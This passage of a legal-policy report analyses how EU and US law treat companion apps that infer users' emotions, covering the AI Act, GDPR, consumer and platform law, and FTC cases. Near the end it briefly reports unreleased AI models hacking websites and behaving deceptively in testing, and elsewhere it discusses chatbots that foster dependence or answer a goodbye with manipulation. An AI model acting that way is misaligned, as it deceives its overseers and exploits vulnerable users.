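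The Commission treats some companion apps as prohibited and others as permitted. One example it gives of significant psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, with addiction-like behaviour and a risk of suicide. A companion that uses affective computing to be more engaging is outside the ban if it is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The two differ in the degree of dependence, which researchers have only begun to measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots increased attachment but had no measurable average effect on emotional health. That result is compatible with serious harm to a small number of people, which a regulator would have to look for among the heaviest users.

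Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator need not show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may qualify as a specific situation. The Commission considers that loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits a lonely adult would therefore have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) to be banned, while one that exploits a lonely 15-year-old could fall under Article 5(1)(b) because of the child's age. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates human emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

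Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a score that averages months of distress is more likely than one night's score to single out people whom Article 5(1)(b) protects, such as users with chronic depression.

### Dates, fines and unfinished guidance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for systems listed in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the general date for transparency duties did not change.

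| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Notice of emotion recognition, Article 50(3) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures, and for a small or medium-sized one, it is the lower. A company with 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €2.8 million for a banned practice and €1.2 million for a missing notice. With 300 employees and the same turnover, it would no longer count as medium-sized, and the limits would be €35 million and €15 million.

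A system launched before the high-risk duties apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch a voice product before December 2027 and describe every later change as minor, so an assessor should keep dated records of model versions and features. According to the transparency guidelines, the exemption does not cover the notice, which older products have needed since 2 August 2026.

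The high-risk guidelines came out as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, no final version appears to have been published.

The transparency guidelines are further along than the high-risk guidelines. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved the content of a draft, which is a step short of formal adoption. Its guidelines on the bans went through the same stage in February 2025, and the Commission now cites them under a later document number. It is unclear whether the Commission has formally adopted the transparency guidelines. They refer to the high-risk guidelines for the meaning of "emotion recognition system", so the Commission's fullest explanation of whom Article 50(3) covers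 is still a draft, although companies must already comply with the article.

### The argument over a general ban

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal for the Act. They called using AI to infer emotions highly undesirable and asked for a ban, with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The proposal had relied mainly on a notice, with high-risk duties for some police and migration uses. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion inference in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The final law kept the ban only for workplaces and schools and made the rest high-risk.

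The case for a general ban draws on the Act's reasoning. Recital 44 expresses doubts about whether emotion inference is reliable, specific and valid across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply equally in shops and offices. A ban would also spare regulators from having to prove significant harm one product at a time.

Supporters of the narrower rule can reply that customers are freer to leave than employees, and that a general ban would take away useful products, such as a watch that helps people notice their own moods. The first argument, about the imbalance of power, explains why work and school came first. It is less convincing for companion apps, because a user who depends emotionally on a character may find leaving it about as hard as leaving a job.

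An extended ban that kept the biometric definition would still not cover an AI companion that infers mood from typed messages. To cover that product, the legislature would have to regulate emotional inference from any kind of data, or regulate what companies may do with those inferences.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were damaging Europe's competitiveness. The Omnibus gave them part of what they wanted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only delayed the obligations and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

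These objections concern high-risk AI in general, but they have some merit here. A studio that films willing volunteers playing a game is in the same category as a police force whose body cameras flag "aggressive posture". But the delay also means that until December 2027, a company can sell a voice companion that infers its users' moods without meeting the Act's accuracy, documentation or oversight duties, as long as it displays a notice and doesn't violate the bans.

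### The example app

The company develops the companion app, sells it under its own name and runs it, so the company is both provider and deployer. The text-only and voice versions are classified differently.

| Question | Text only | With voice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an emotion recognition system? | No, if the distress score uses only the words | Yes, if the score or the reply is designed to use tone of voice |
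| Can employers or schools use it on staff or students? | Article 5(1)(f) does not apply | No, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Is it high-risk under point 1(c)? | No | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |
| What must users be told? | That they are talking to AI | Also that the app estimates their emotions |
| Do the bans on manipulation and exploitation apply? | Yes | Yes |

The text version is probably an emotion recognition system too if the software uses the typing rhythm in the app's event log to estimate mood or to predict that a user intends to cancel. The company could avoid this classification by deleting the typing data. It might also take the voice version outside the definition by transcribing speech and scoring only the transcript.

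Either change would remove the duties that come with emotion recognition, but the app could still use a distress score to time its sponsored suggestions. If the company says it no longer uses tone, the assessor should check this with a paired-input voice test.

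## Applying EU data protection, platform and consumer law

A companion app that infers emotion only from typed words avoids the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition, but it still processes personal data and sells to consumers. Article 2(7) of the Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, unaffected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a product the Act permits can therefore be illegal under the GDPR. According to Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, the EU has no law specifically on AI companions, so regulators must apply general rules to them.

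### A legal basis for each use

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including guesses, so a "distressed" score attached to a user's account is personal data even when it is wrong. Under Article 6, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses the score. A commercial app has three realistic options: the processing is necessary for its contract with the user, the user has consented, or the company has a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not override.

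A company can rely on its contract with a user only for data processing that the service cannot work without. An AI companion has to process a sad message to answer it, but it can do so without using the sender's mood to choose an advertisement. Legitimate interests are also a weak basis for such advertising. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though the service was free. People presumably expect this even less from a character they confide in. The remaining basis is consent. It has to be specific and freely given, so a user who refuses mood-based advertising should normally still be able to chat.

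Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. To judge compatibility, regulators consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context of collection, how sensitive the data are, how the new use would affect the person, and any safeguards. If a company builds a score to trigger a crisis line and later uses it to time advertisements, almost all of these factors weigh against the new use. An assessor can check for such reuse by comparing the programs that read the score with the purposes listed in the privacy notice.

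Users can also ask for a copy of their data under Article 15, and the company normally has a month to reply. This is the closest that EU law comes to Picard's affective symmetry, although users have to know to ask. An assessor can check compliance by having test users request their data. If the reply omits a score found in the data-flow inventory, this is probably a breach, but the check doesn't work for implicit inference because there is no score to disclose.

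Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Most advertisements don't have such effects. The EU's privacy regulators have said that targeting can qualify when it exploits a known vulnerability, for example by regularly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. A price high enough to stop someone from buying a product could also qualify, though a $4 surcharge probably would not. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Article 22 could therefore apply to the app's distress scores if it sold them to a lender or an insurer.

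### When a mood becomes health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of "special categories" of data, including data about mental health, unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. For a companion app, the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent, which requires a clear statement, so continued use of the app is not enough.

Article 9 does not list emotions, so the legal question is when a mood reveals something about a person's health. The Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly. In 2022 it held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else. In the Meta case, it held that sensitive data are protected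 even if the information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it.

No court appears to have applied these principles to a mood score, but they suggest something like this:

| What the company stores | Health data? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Annoyed with the app" | No | It is a passing reaction |
| "Sad tonight" | Probably not on its own | Ordinary sadness is not a health condition |
| "Distressed" on 20 of the last 30 nights | Probably | The pattern suggests depression or anxiety |
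| "Possible suicide risk" | Yes | It assesses mental health directly |
| A message about the user's antidepressants | Yes | The words reveal it before any scoring |

Because an inference can count as health data even if it is wrong, a month of mistaken flags could amount to health data about a healthy person. The last row has the widest consequences. In the Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. An AI companion's chat logs will almost certainly include messages about health, so the company should obtain explicit consent for the logs whether or not it calculates a score.

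The GDPR's exception for vital interests rarely covers protective uses such as offering a crisis line, because it applies only if the person cannot give consent. The company should therefore ask for consent to detect distress for safety reasons, and ask separately about advertising. A combined request would pressure users to accept the advertising in order to get the crisis line.

### Voice data and the Budapest Bank case

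Article 9 of the GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when the purpose is to identify someone, and the GDPR counts data as biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. A voice recording analysed for sadness is therefore usually not biometric data for the purposes of Article 9, although it is under the AI Act. If an app also used the voice to log the user in, that use would fall under Article 9.

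It is unsettled how the AI Act's definition of biometric data relates to the GDPR's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that, under recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition. In its guidelines, the Commission instead applies the AI Act's own wording. If a court preferred the narrower GDPR definition, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside even the workplace ban because they do not identify anyone.

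Hungary's data protection authority dealt with voice analysis before the AI Act existed. Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to look for keywords and estimate the callers' emotional state. The software ranked the calls, and staff used the ranking to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The bank told callers that it recorded them, but not that it analysed their emotions. It relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers, preventing complaints and improving quality.

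In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €670,000. It found that the bank had assessed its own need for the analysis without seriously weighing the effect on customers, who could not object to something they did not know about. The bank had recognised in its impact assessment that the processing was high-risk but offered no real remedy. The authority considered that only free and informed consent could justify analysing customers in this way, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The software also assessed the bank's employees, and the authority required the bank to balance its interests against theirs separately because of their subordinate position.

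The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, which fits the GDPR's definition of biometric data because the bank was not using voices to identify callers. Since the decision did not depend on biometric or health data, it is also useful for assessing text products. The same criticisms (secrecy, weak balancing of interests and no way to object) would apply to software that scored typed complaints.

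### The Replika fine

Italy's data protection authority has taken the best-known action against a companion app. In February 2023 it blocked Luka, the American company behind Replika, from processing Italian users' data. Luka said it excluded minors, but its sign-up process asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. In April 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its different uses of data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no age checks when the authority intervened. It also found flaws in the checks Luka added later. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka could challenge the fine in court, but no ruling on an appeal appears to be public.

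The authority penalised Replika's developer for failings such as missing legal bases and age checks, although the case is sometimes cited as a penalty for emotional manipulation. It did not have to decide whether Replika inferred moods or made anyone dependent. Missing legal bases and age checks are much easier to prove, so an assessor with limited time should check for them first.

### Advertising bans for online platforms

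The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, contains two advertising bans, summarised by the German privacy foundation Stiftung Datenschutz (2026). Article 26(3) prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data. Article 28(2) prohibits them from showing advertisements based on any profiling that uses a user's personal data when they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Both bans apply even with the user's explicit consent, so a platform cannot use a distress score that amounts to health data to select advertisements.

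The bans do not cover most companion apps, however. An online platform, in the DSA, stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. A private conversation with a character is not public. The likely results are:

- **An assistant inside a social network**, such as Snapchat's My AI, belongs to a service that is a platform.
- **A companion app with a public gallery of characters made by users** is probably a platform at least for the gallery. Whether the bans extend to advertisements in its private chats is open to argument.
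- **An app that offers only private chats** is probably not a platform.

Small companies, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are largely exempt in any case. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) described standalone chatbots as in a regulatory grey zone. In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, proposed that the EU add "online chatbots" to the DSA as a separate category and designate the large ones as very large search engines (CCDH, 2026). Designation would bring duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not these advertising bans, which apply only to platforms.

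### Pressure on vulnerable consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any company that sells to consumers, whatever signal it uses to infer emotions. A regulator has to show that a practice is likely to make people take a "transactional decision", such as buying or cancelling, that they would not otherwise have taken. Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the directive does not require significant harm.

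The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the person's ability to make an informed decision. A companion app may well have such power, since it has information about the user's troubles and the user may be attached to the character. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives the example of a company that learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements.

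Pressure is harder to establish. A mattress advertisement that happens to arrive on a bad night exerts little, while an AI character that begs the user to upgrade exerts a lot. One relevant factor is whether the company knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Knowledge is usually hard to prove, but a logged distress score is written evidence of it. Perversely, a company that relies on implicit inference can more plausibly claim it did not know.

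Regulators normally assess a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, regulators instead assess its effect on the average member of that group. An app that shows a suggestion only to users it flags as distressed has arguably defined such a group by flagging them.

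A separate rule protects people who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the company could reasonably foresee the effect on them. Chronic depression probably fits this description, but bereavement or a month of loneliness fits it less well. Which standard applies can decide a case, because a suggestion that would barely affect most adults may be hard to resist for someone who has not slept for a week.

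The Consumer Rights Directive also requires online sellers to tell buyers when they have personalised a price by automated means, though sellers don't have to say which data they used.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI. It judged the AI Act, the GDPR and this directive promising, but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, also considers existing rules insufficient for AI companions that carry advertising. The directive's general wording makes it adaptable, but a regulator has to assemble the evidence for each case. A randomised trial of the kind described earlier would supply much of that evidence by showing whether flagged users buy things they would not otherwise have bought.

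### The KIDS Act and emotional dependence

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate AI companions directly. Article 14 would require companies to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that this duty would cover general chatbots as well as companions, if minors can use them. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they were small, keep monitoring them afterwards.

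Article 14 would also stop a chatbot from reusing information or analysis from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. For example, the chatbot could use a distress score from the previous day to trigger a crisis message, but not to make its character more affectionate.

Galissaire (2026) writes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the proposed act's safeguards would apply to every user unless the company has established that the user is over 18, and that the AI Act's supervisors would enforce them for chatbots. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that fines would reach 6%. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states.

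Roeingh objects that nobody has defined where attachment ends and dependence begins. A lonely teenager may take comfort from a companion app without obvious harm. Months of messages may make the teenager rely on the app even if each one is harmless. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Companies would have to predict all this before launch. Roeingh adds that a model can become warm and agreeable through ordinary training, which Article 14 does not expressly address.

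The objection is a good one, but under a "likely" standard regulators need not diagnose any particular child and could compare designs instead. In a trial, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and measured the change in attachment, and De Freitas and colleagues counted manipulative replies to a goodbye. Both studies were of adults, though, and few ethics committees would let researchers try to make children dependent. Regulators would probably settle on a list of suspect behaviours, such as claiming to suffer when the child leaves or discouraging other friendships. These behaviours are easy to test for, but the list would miss a child who comes to depend on a companion that is merely pleasant and always available.

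### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a directly applicable regulation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the provisions that matter most here:

| Article | What it would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | Extend vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement | Excludes milder distress |
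| 12 | Ban advertising based on profiling with special-category data, or on profiling known minors | Ordinary moods remain usable |
| 13 | Ban harmful personalised pricing for minors and vulnerable consumers | The seller must know "with reasonable certainty" |

Article 12 would close much of the gap in the DSA because it would apply to private chat apps as well as platforms. But the proposal omits the wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the Commission's impact assessment had favoured. A company could still target advertisements at people who are sad on a given evening, if the score is not health data and the practice is not otherwise unfair.

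The threshold in Article 13 would reward inaccurate software. Only about 30% of the users flagged by the example app's ordinary detector are distressed, and the figure is 51% at the stricter setting. The company could argue that neither figure amounts to reasonable certainty, and the proposal expressly says it would not have to collect more data to find out.

Commentators disagree about Article 5(3). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group EDRi, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She stresses that exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. Many lonely people would not meet a test of grave misfortune.

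The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye could then be unfair even if they bought nothing. Article 17 mainly requires an off switch for addictive features, including some AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that companies will make the controls tiresome and then blame the law, as happened with cookie banners. People who find it hard to leave an AI companion are also unlikely to look for the switch.

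The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. As of mid-November, neither Parliament nor the member states had taken a position on them.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They are in a separate package from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. A leaked draft would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have excluded many inferences from mood. The published proposal omitted this limit.

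It did keep a narrower concept of personal data, under which information would not be personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the individual. An advertising partner that receives recent messages without a name could then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it, even though the messages themselves may identify the writer. Commissioner Michael McGrath was still discussing the package as unfinished on 23 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The current GDPR applies until the package passes.

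### The example app

In the text-only companion app, the same distress score is lawful for some purposes and probably unlawful for others:

| Use of the score | Under the GDPR | Under consumer and platform law |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a reply | The contract may cover ordinary moods; health data need explicit consent | Unfair if the reply pressures the user to buy |
| Showing a crisis line | Explicit consent, separate from advertising | No obvious objection |
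| Timing a sponsored suggestion | Consent, explicit for health data | Possibly undue influence; banned if the app is a platform and the score is health data |
| Withholding a discount | Consent, which few users would give | Possibly undue influence, and the company may have to disclose a personalised price |

The assessor should ask for the consent screens, the impact assessment and the record of how long the company keeps each score. Deleting scores after each session would make them less likely to count as health data, although the chat logs would still need explicit consent. If a suggestion appears more often after distressed messages, but the privacy notice mentions the score only in connection with safety, the assessor has evidence of a GDPR breach even without proof that anyone bought anything.

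## Judging the product by the FTC's record

In the United States, the same app falls under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, a much shorter rule that forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. It does not mention emotions, biometric data or AI, so it covers typed messages and recorded voices alike. To determine what it requires, an assessor must rely on two legal tests and on how the FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, has applied them.

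### Deception and unfairness

A company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A point is material if it is likely to affect what people do, such as whether they subscribe. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. Under a 1983 policy, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of a particular group would understand a claim aimed at that group. A claim aimed at grieving people could therefore be deceptive even if it would not mislead most adults.

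A practice can be unfair even if everything the company says is true. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* quotes the test that Congress wrote into law in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

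In 1980, the FTC explained what makes an injury "substantial." The injury is usually financial, though a risk to health or safety can also qualify. A small loss can be enough if it falls on many people. Emotional harm alone ordinarily does not qualify. This makes the test easier to meet than the AI Act's ban on manipulation when a company overcharges thousands of users by a few dollars, and harder when a chatbot only makes its users sad. The FTC also said that sellers can obstruct free choice by exerting undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as by offering fraudulent cures to people with cancer.

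The FTC's past actions differ in legal weight. An order binds only the company it names, and most orders are settlements that no court has tested. Policy statements and staff posts explain how officials read the law but bind nobody. The FTC uses an inquiry to gather information, and a complaint from an outside group is only a request for the FTC to act. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but a company that violates a final order can owe up to $53,088 for each violation.

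### Rite Aid's false alarms

The FTC order most relevant to a faulty emotion detector comes from a settlement, announced in December 2023, with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition against shoplifting in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers' faces with a database of suspected offenders and produced thousands of false matches. It matched some customers to people whom Rite Aid had added to the database because of events thousands of miles away. Acting on these matches, employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police or accused them in front of their families.

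The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not told customers about the system or asked either vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. It also alleged that the company had accepted blurry images and had not tracked false alarms after the launch. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as an example.

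The order's wording may cover more than identifying people. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the ban covered "Facial Recognition or Analysis Systems". A shop camera used to detect angry faces and predict trouble might well be an analysis system, but Rite Aid's software matched faces, and the FTC alleged nothing about emotions.

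A company that buys a distress classifier without asking for its sensitivity and specificity, and never counts its false alarms, has neglected much the same checks as Rite Aid. The injuries are harder to compare, because being searched by a shop employee is a more concrete injury than receiving an unwanted mattress advertisement. The comparison is closest when an emotion score leads to something serious, such as a call to the police because a user seems suicidal.

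In its Rite Aid complaint, the FTC also alleged that false alarms were more likely in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In an August 2026 policy statement, it gave up discrimination claims under Section 5, whether they allege intentional discrimination or only unequal effects. The FTC would therefore not bring a Section 5 discrimination claim against an app that misread women more often than men. The women it misread could presumably still count as injured consumers, because the unfairness test does not depend on whether the injured people share a race or sex.

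### An advertising service that didn't listen

In the Cox Media Group case, the company sold an intrusive inference it could not make. From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, offered small businesses a service called Active Listening. They said it used AI to pick up relevant conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers and then show ads to the people talking. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) quotes Cox's marketing: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely."

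According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The companies bought email lists from data brokers, resold them at a large markup, and did not reliably reach people in the areas customers had paid for. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and its two partners $25,000 each, $930,000 in total, to compensate Cox's business customers. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports that the FTC finalized the orders on 26 August 2026 and that they last 20 years. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing.

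The FTC added that Active Listening would have been illegal even if it had worked, because the companies would have collected and used people's voices without adequate consent. The companies had told their customers that consumers "opted in" by accepting the terms of service when they downloaded apps. The FTC said that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent to such an invasive service, or to the use of voice data from inside people's homes.

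The FTC did not explain in its announcement which of the two tests a working service would have failed, but unfairness seems the better fit. People cannot reasonably avoid a microphone they do not know is listening, and more relevant advertising does little to offset the recording of private conversations. Injury is harder to show, because under the 1980 policy it mainly means financial loss or physical risk. The FTC evidently considered secret listening in the home serious enough, but no court had to decide whether the FTC was right.

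This part of the case is therefore weaker authority than the rest. The orders forbid the companies to misrepresent their services, their use of voice data and consumers' consent, but there was no actual recording for the orders to rest on. Cox's supposed targets also did not think anyone was listening, whereas companion app users send their messages deliberately. The closer parallel is with how the app then uses those messages, since someone who confides in a character does not by doing so agree to let its owner sell advertising based on their distress.

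The orders define voice data to include transcripts, so a company under such an order could not claim to have stopped using voice data merely because it had converted the speech to text. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a product that scores only transcripts probably falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. The companies must also keep, for five years, any tests or studies that contradict their marketing claims. An assessor can ask any vendor of emotion detection for the same material, although a vendor without such an order may have thrown it away.

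The FTC also accused MindSift and 1010 Digital Works of giving Cox the means to deceive by supplying the false sales pitches and the answers to sceptical customers. Frankfurt Kurnit contrasts this with the case of Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce fake product reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, saying that the order "unduly burdens artificial intelligence (AI) innovation" (quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation, 2026, a free-market legal group). On this reasoning, a vendor that sells a distress classifier is fairly safe from the current FTC if a customer misuses it, but not if the vendor also writes the customer's misleading privacy notice. The Rytr reversal also shows that an order can be undone when the agency's leadership changes.

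### What remains of the 2023 guidance

The FTC came closest to addressing emotion inference in its May 2023 policy statement on biometric information. Mondaq's *FTC Issues Policy Statement Regarding Biometric Information* quotes the definition, which covers data depicting "physical, biological, or behavioral traits" of an identifiable person's body. The statement's examples include voice and typing pattern. In its announcement, the FTC (2023) mentioned technologies said to determine personality traits, aptitudes or demeanour. A voice product that estimates mood fits this description, and so would an app that inferred stress from typing rhythm. An app that relied on word choice alone probably would not, so the statement distinguishes text from voice in roughly the same way as the EU's AI Act, although Section 5 itself makes no such distinction.

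The FTC's statement lists factors that may make the use of biometric information unfair, including using it secretly or in unexpected ways, failing to assess foreseeable harms beforehand, failing to examine what outside partners do with it, and failing to monitor the technology afterwards. Under the statement, unsupported claims of accuracy can also be deceptive. This applies directly to a vendor that reports accuracy on acted emotions and sells the product for use on real ones.

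Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya's *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* appears to still stand. It was on the FTC's website in January 2026, with all three listed as former commissioners, and no withdrawal appears to have been announced since. But the FTC now has only two members, both Republicans, and neither adopted the statement. An assessor can use it as a checklist without assuming that the current FTC would bring a case based on it.

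A 2023 staff post, *The Luring Test*, deals with chatbots more directly. In it, Atleson, then a lawyer in the FTC's advertising division, warned companies against using people's trust in chatbots to steer them, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about matters such as money and health. He named companionship chatbots among the products that can influence people's emotions, and wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. A practice can also be illegal even if it harms only some customers, which matters for an app whose effects fall mainly on its most dependent users. He added that people should know if an answer steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

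It is unclear whether the FTC still hosts *The Luring Test*, though New York University's compliance programme has republished it. *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* reports that the agency removed around 300 posts about AI, consumer protection and its lawsuits. Even in 2023, *The Luring Test* was only a staff lawyer's explanation of the law. Most of what it says about labelling advertisements follows from the ordinary deception test and would still apply if the post were deleted.

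Two proposals from 2026 give a better idea of the current FTC's interests. One, on accuracy in AI systems, drew the "national nanny" criticism discussed below. The other, published in August, concerns personalised prices. According to Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC is worried about companies that set individual prices using personal data, including estimates of how much someone is willing to pay. PPC Land reports that the FTC would treat such pricing as probably unfair or deceptive if the company did not disclose it. Secretly withholding a discount from distressed users would be an obvious candidate for that treatment. No final version of the proposal appears to be public.

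### Inquiries into chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The study mainly concerns children and teenagers. The FTC asked the companies how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, test for harm before and after launch, and use or share personal information from conversations.

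DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), an analysis by a law firm that Atleson has since joined, reports that the detailed questions also cover subscriptions, in-app purchases, advertising, and features meant to make sessions longer or more frequent. If the companies have compared session length with users' moods, the FTC might learn of it from their answers. But the FTC doesn't explicitly ask in any of the published questions whether a company infers emotion, so a company that relies on implicit inference could answer truthfully without mentioning it.

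No findings from the chatbot study appear to be public as of early December 2026. DLA Piper notes that such studies often take years, though the surveillance pricing study produced initial staff findings in about six months. The FTC does not use 6(b) answers directly for law enforcement, but they can help it decide where to investigate. When the orders went out, Commissioner Mark Meador, now one of the FTC's two remaining members, called chatbots "products like any other" and wrote that the agency should not hesitate to act if later investigations found violations.

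The subpoenas of October 2026 are more serious because they are part of an enforcement investigation. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each company received more than 50 pages of demands for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

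The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing, and nothing made public so far connects it with emotion inference. It is relevant here because the FTC would also need marketing materials and privacy policies to show that a company had misled people about its use of their moods. An investigation can end without a finding against the company, so the subpoenas are not evidence that either company broke the law.

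### HireVue, Replika and Snap

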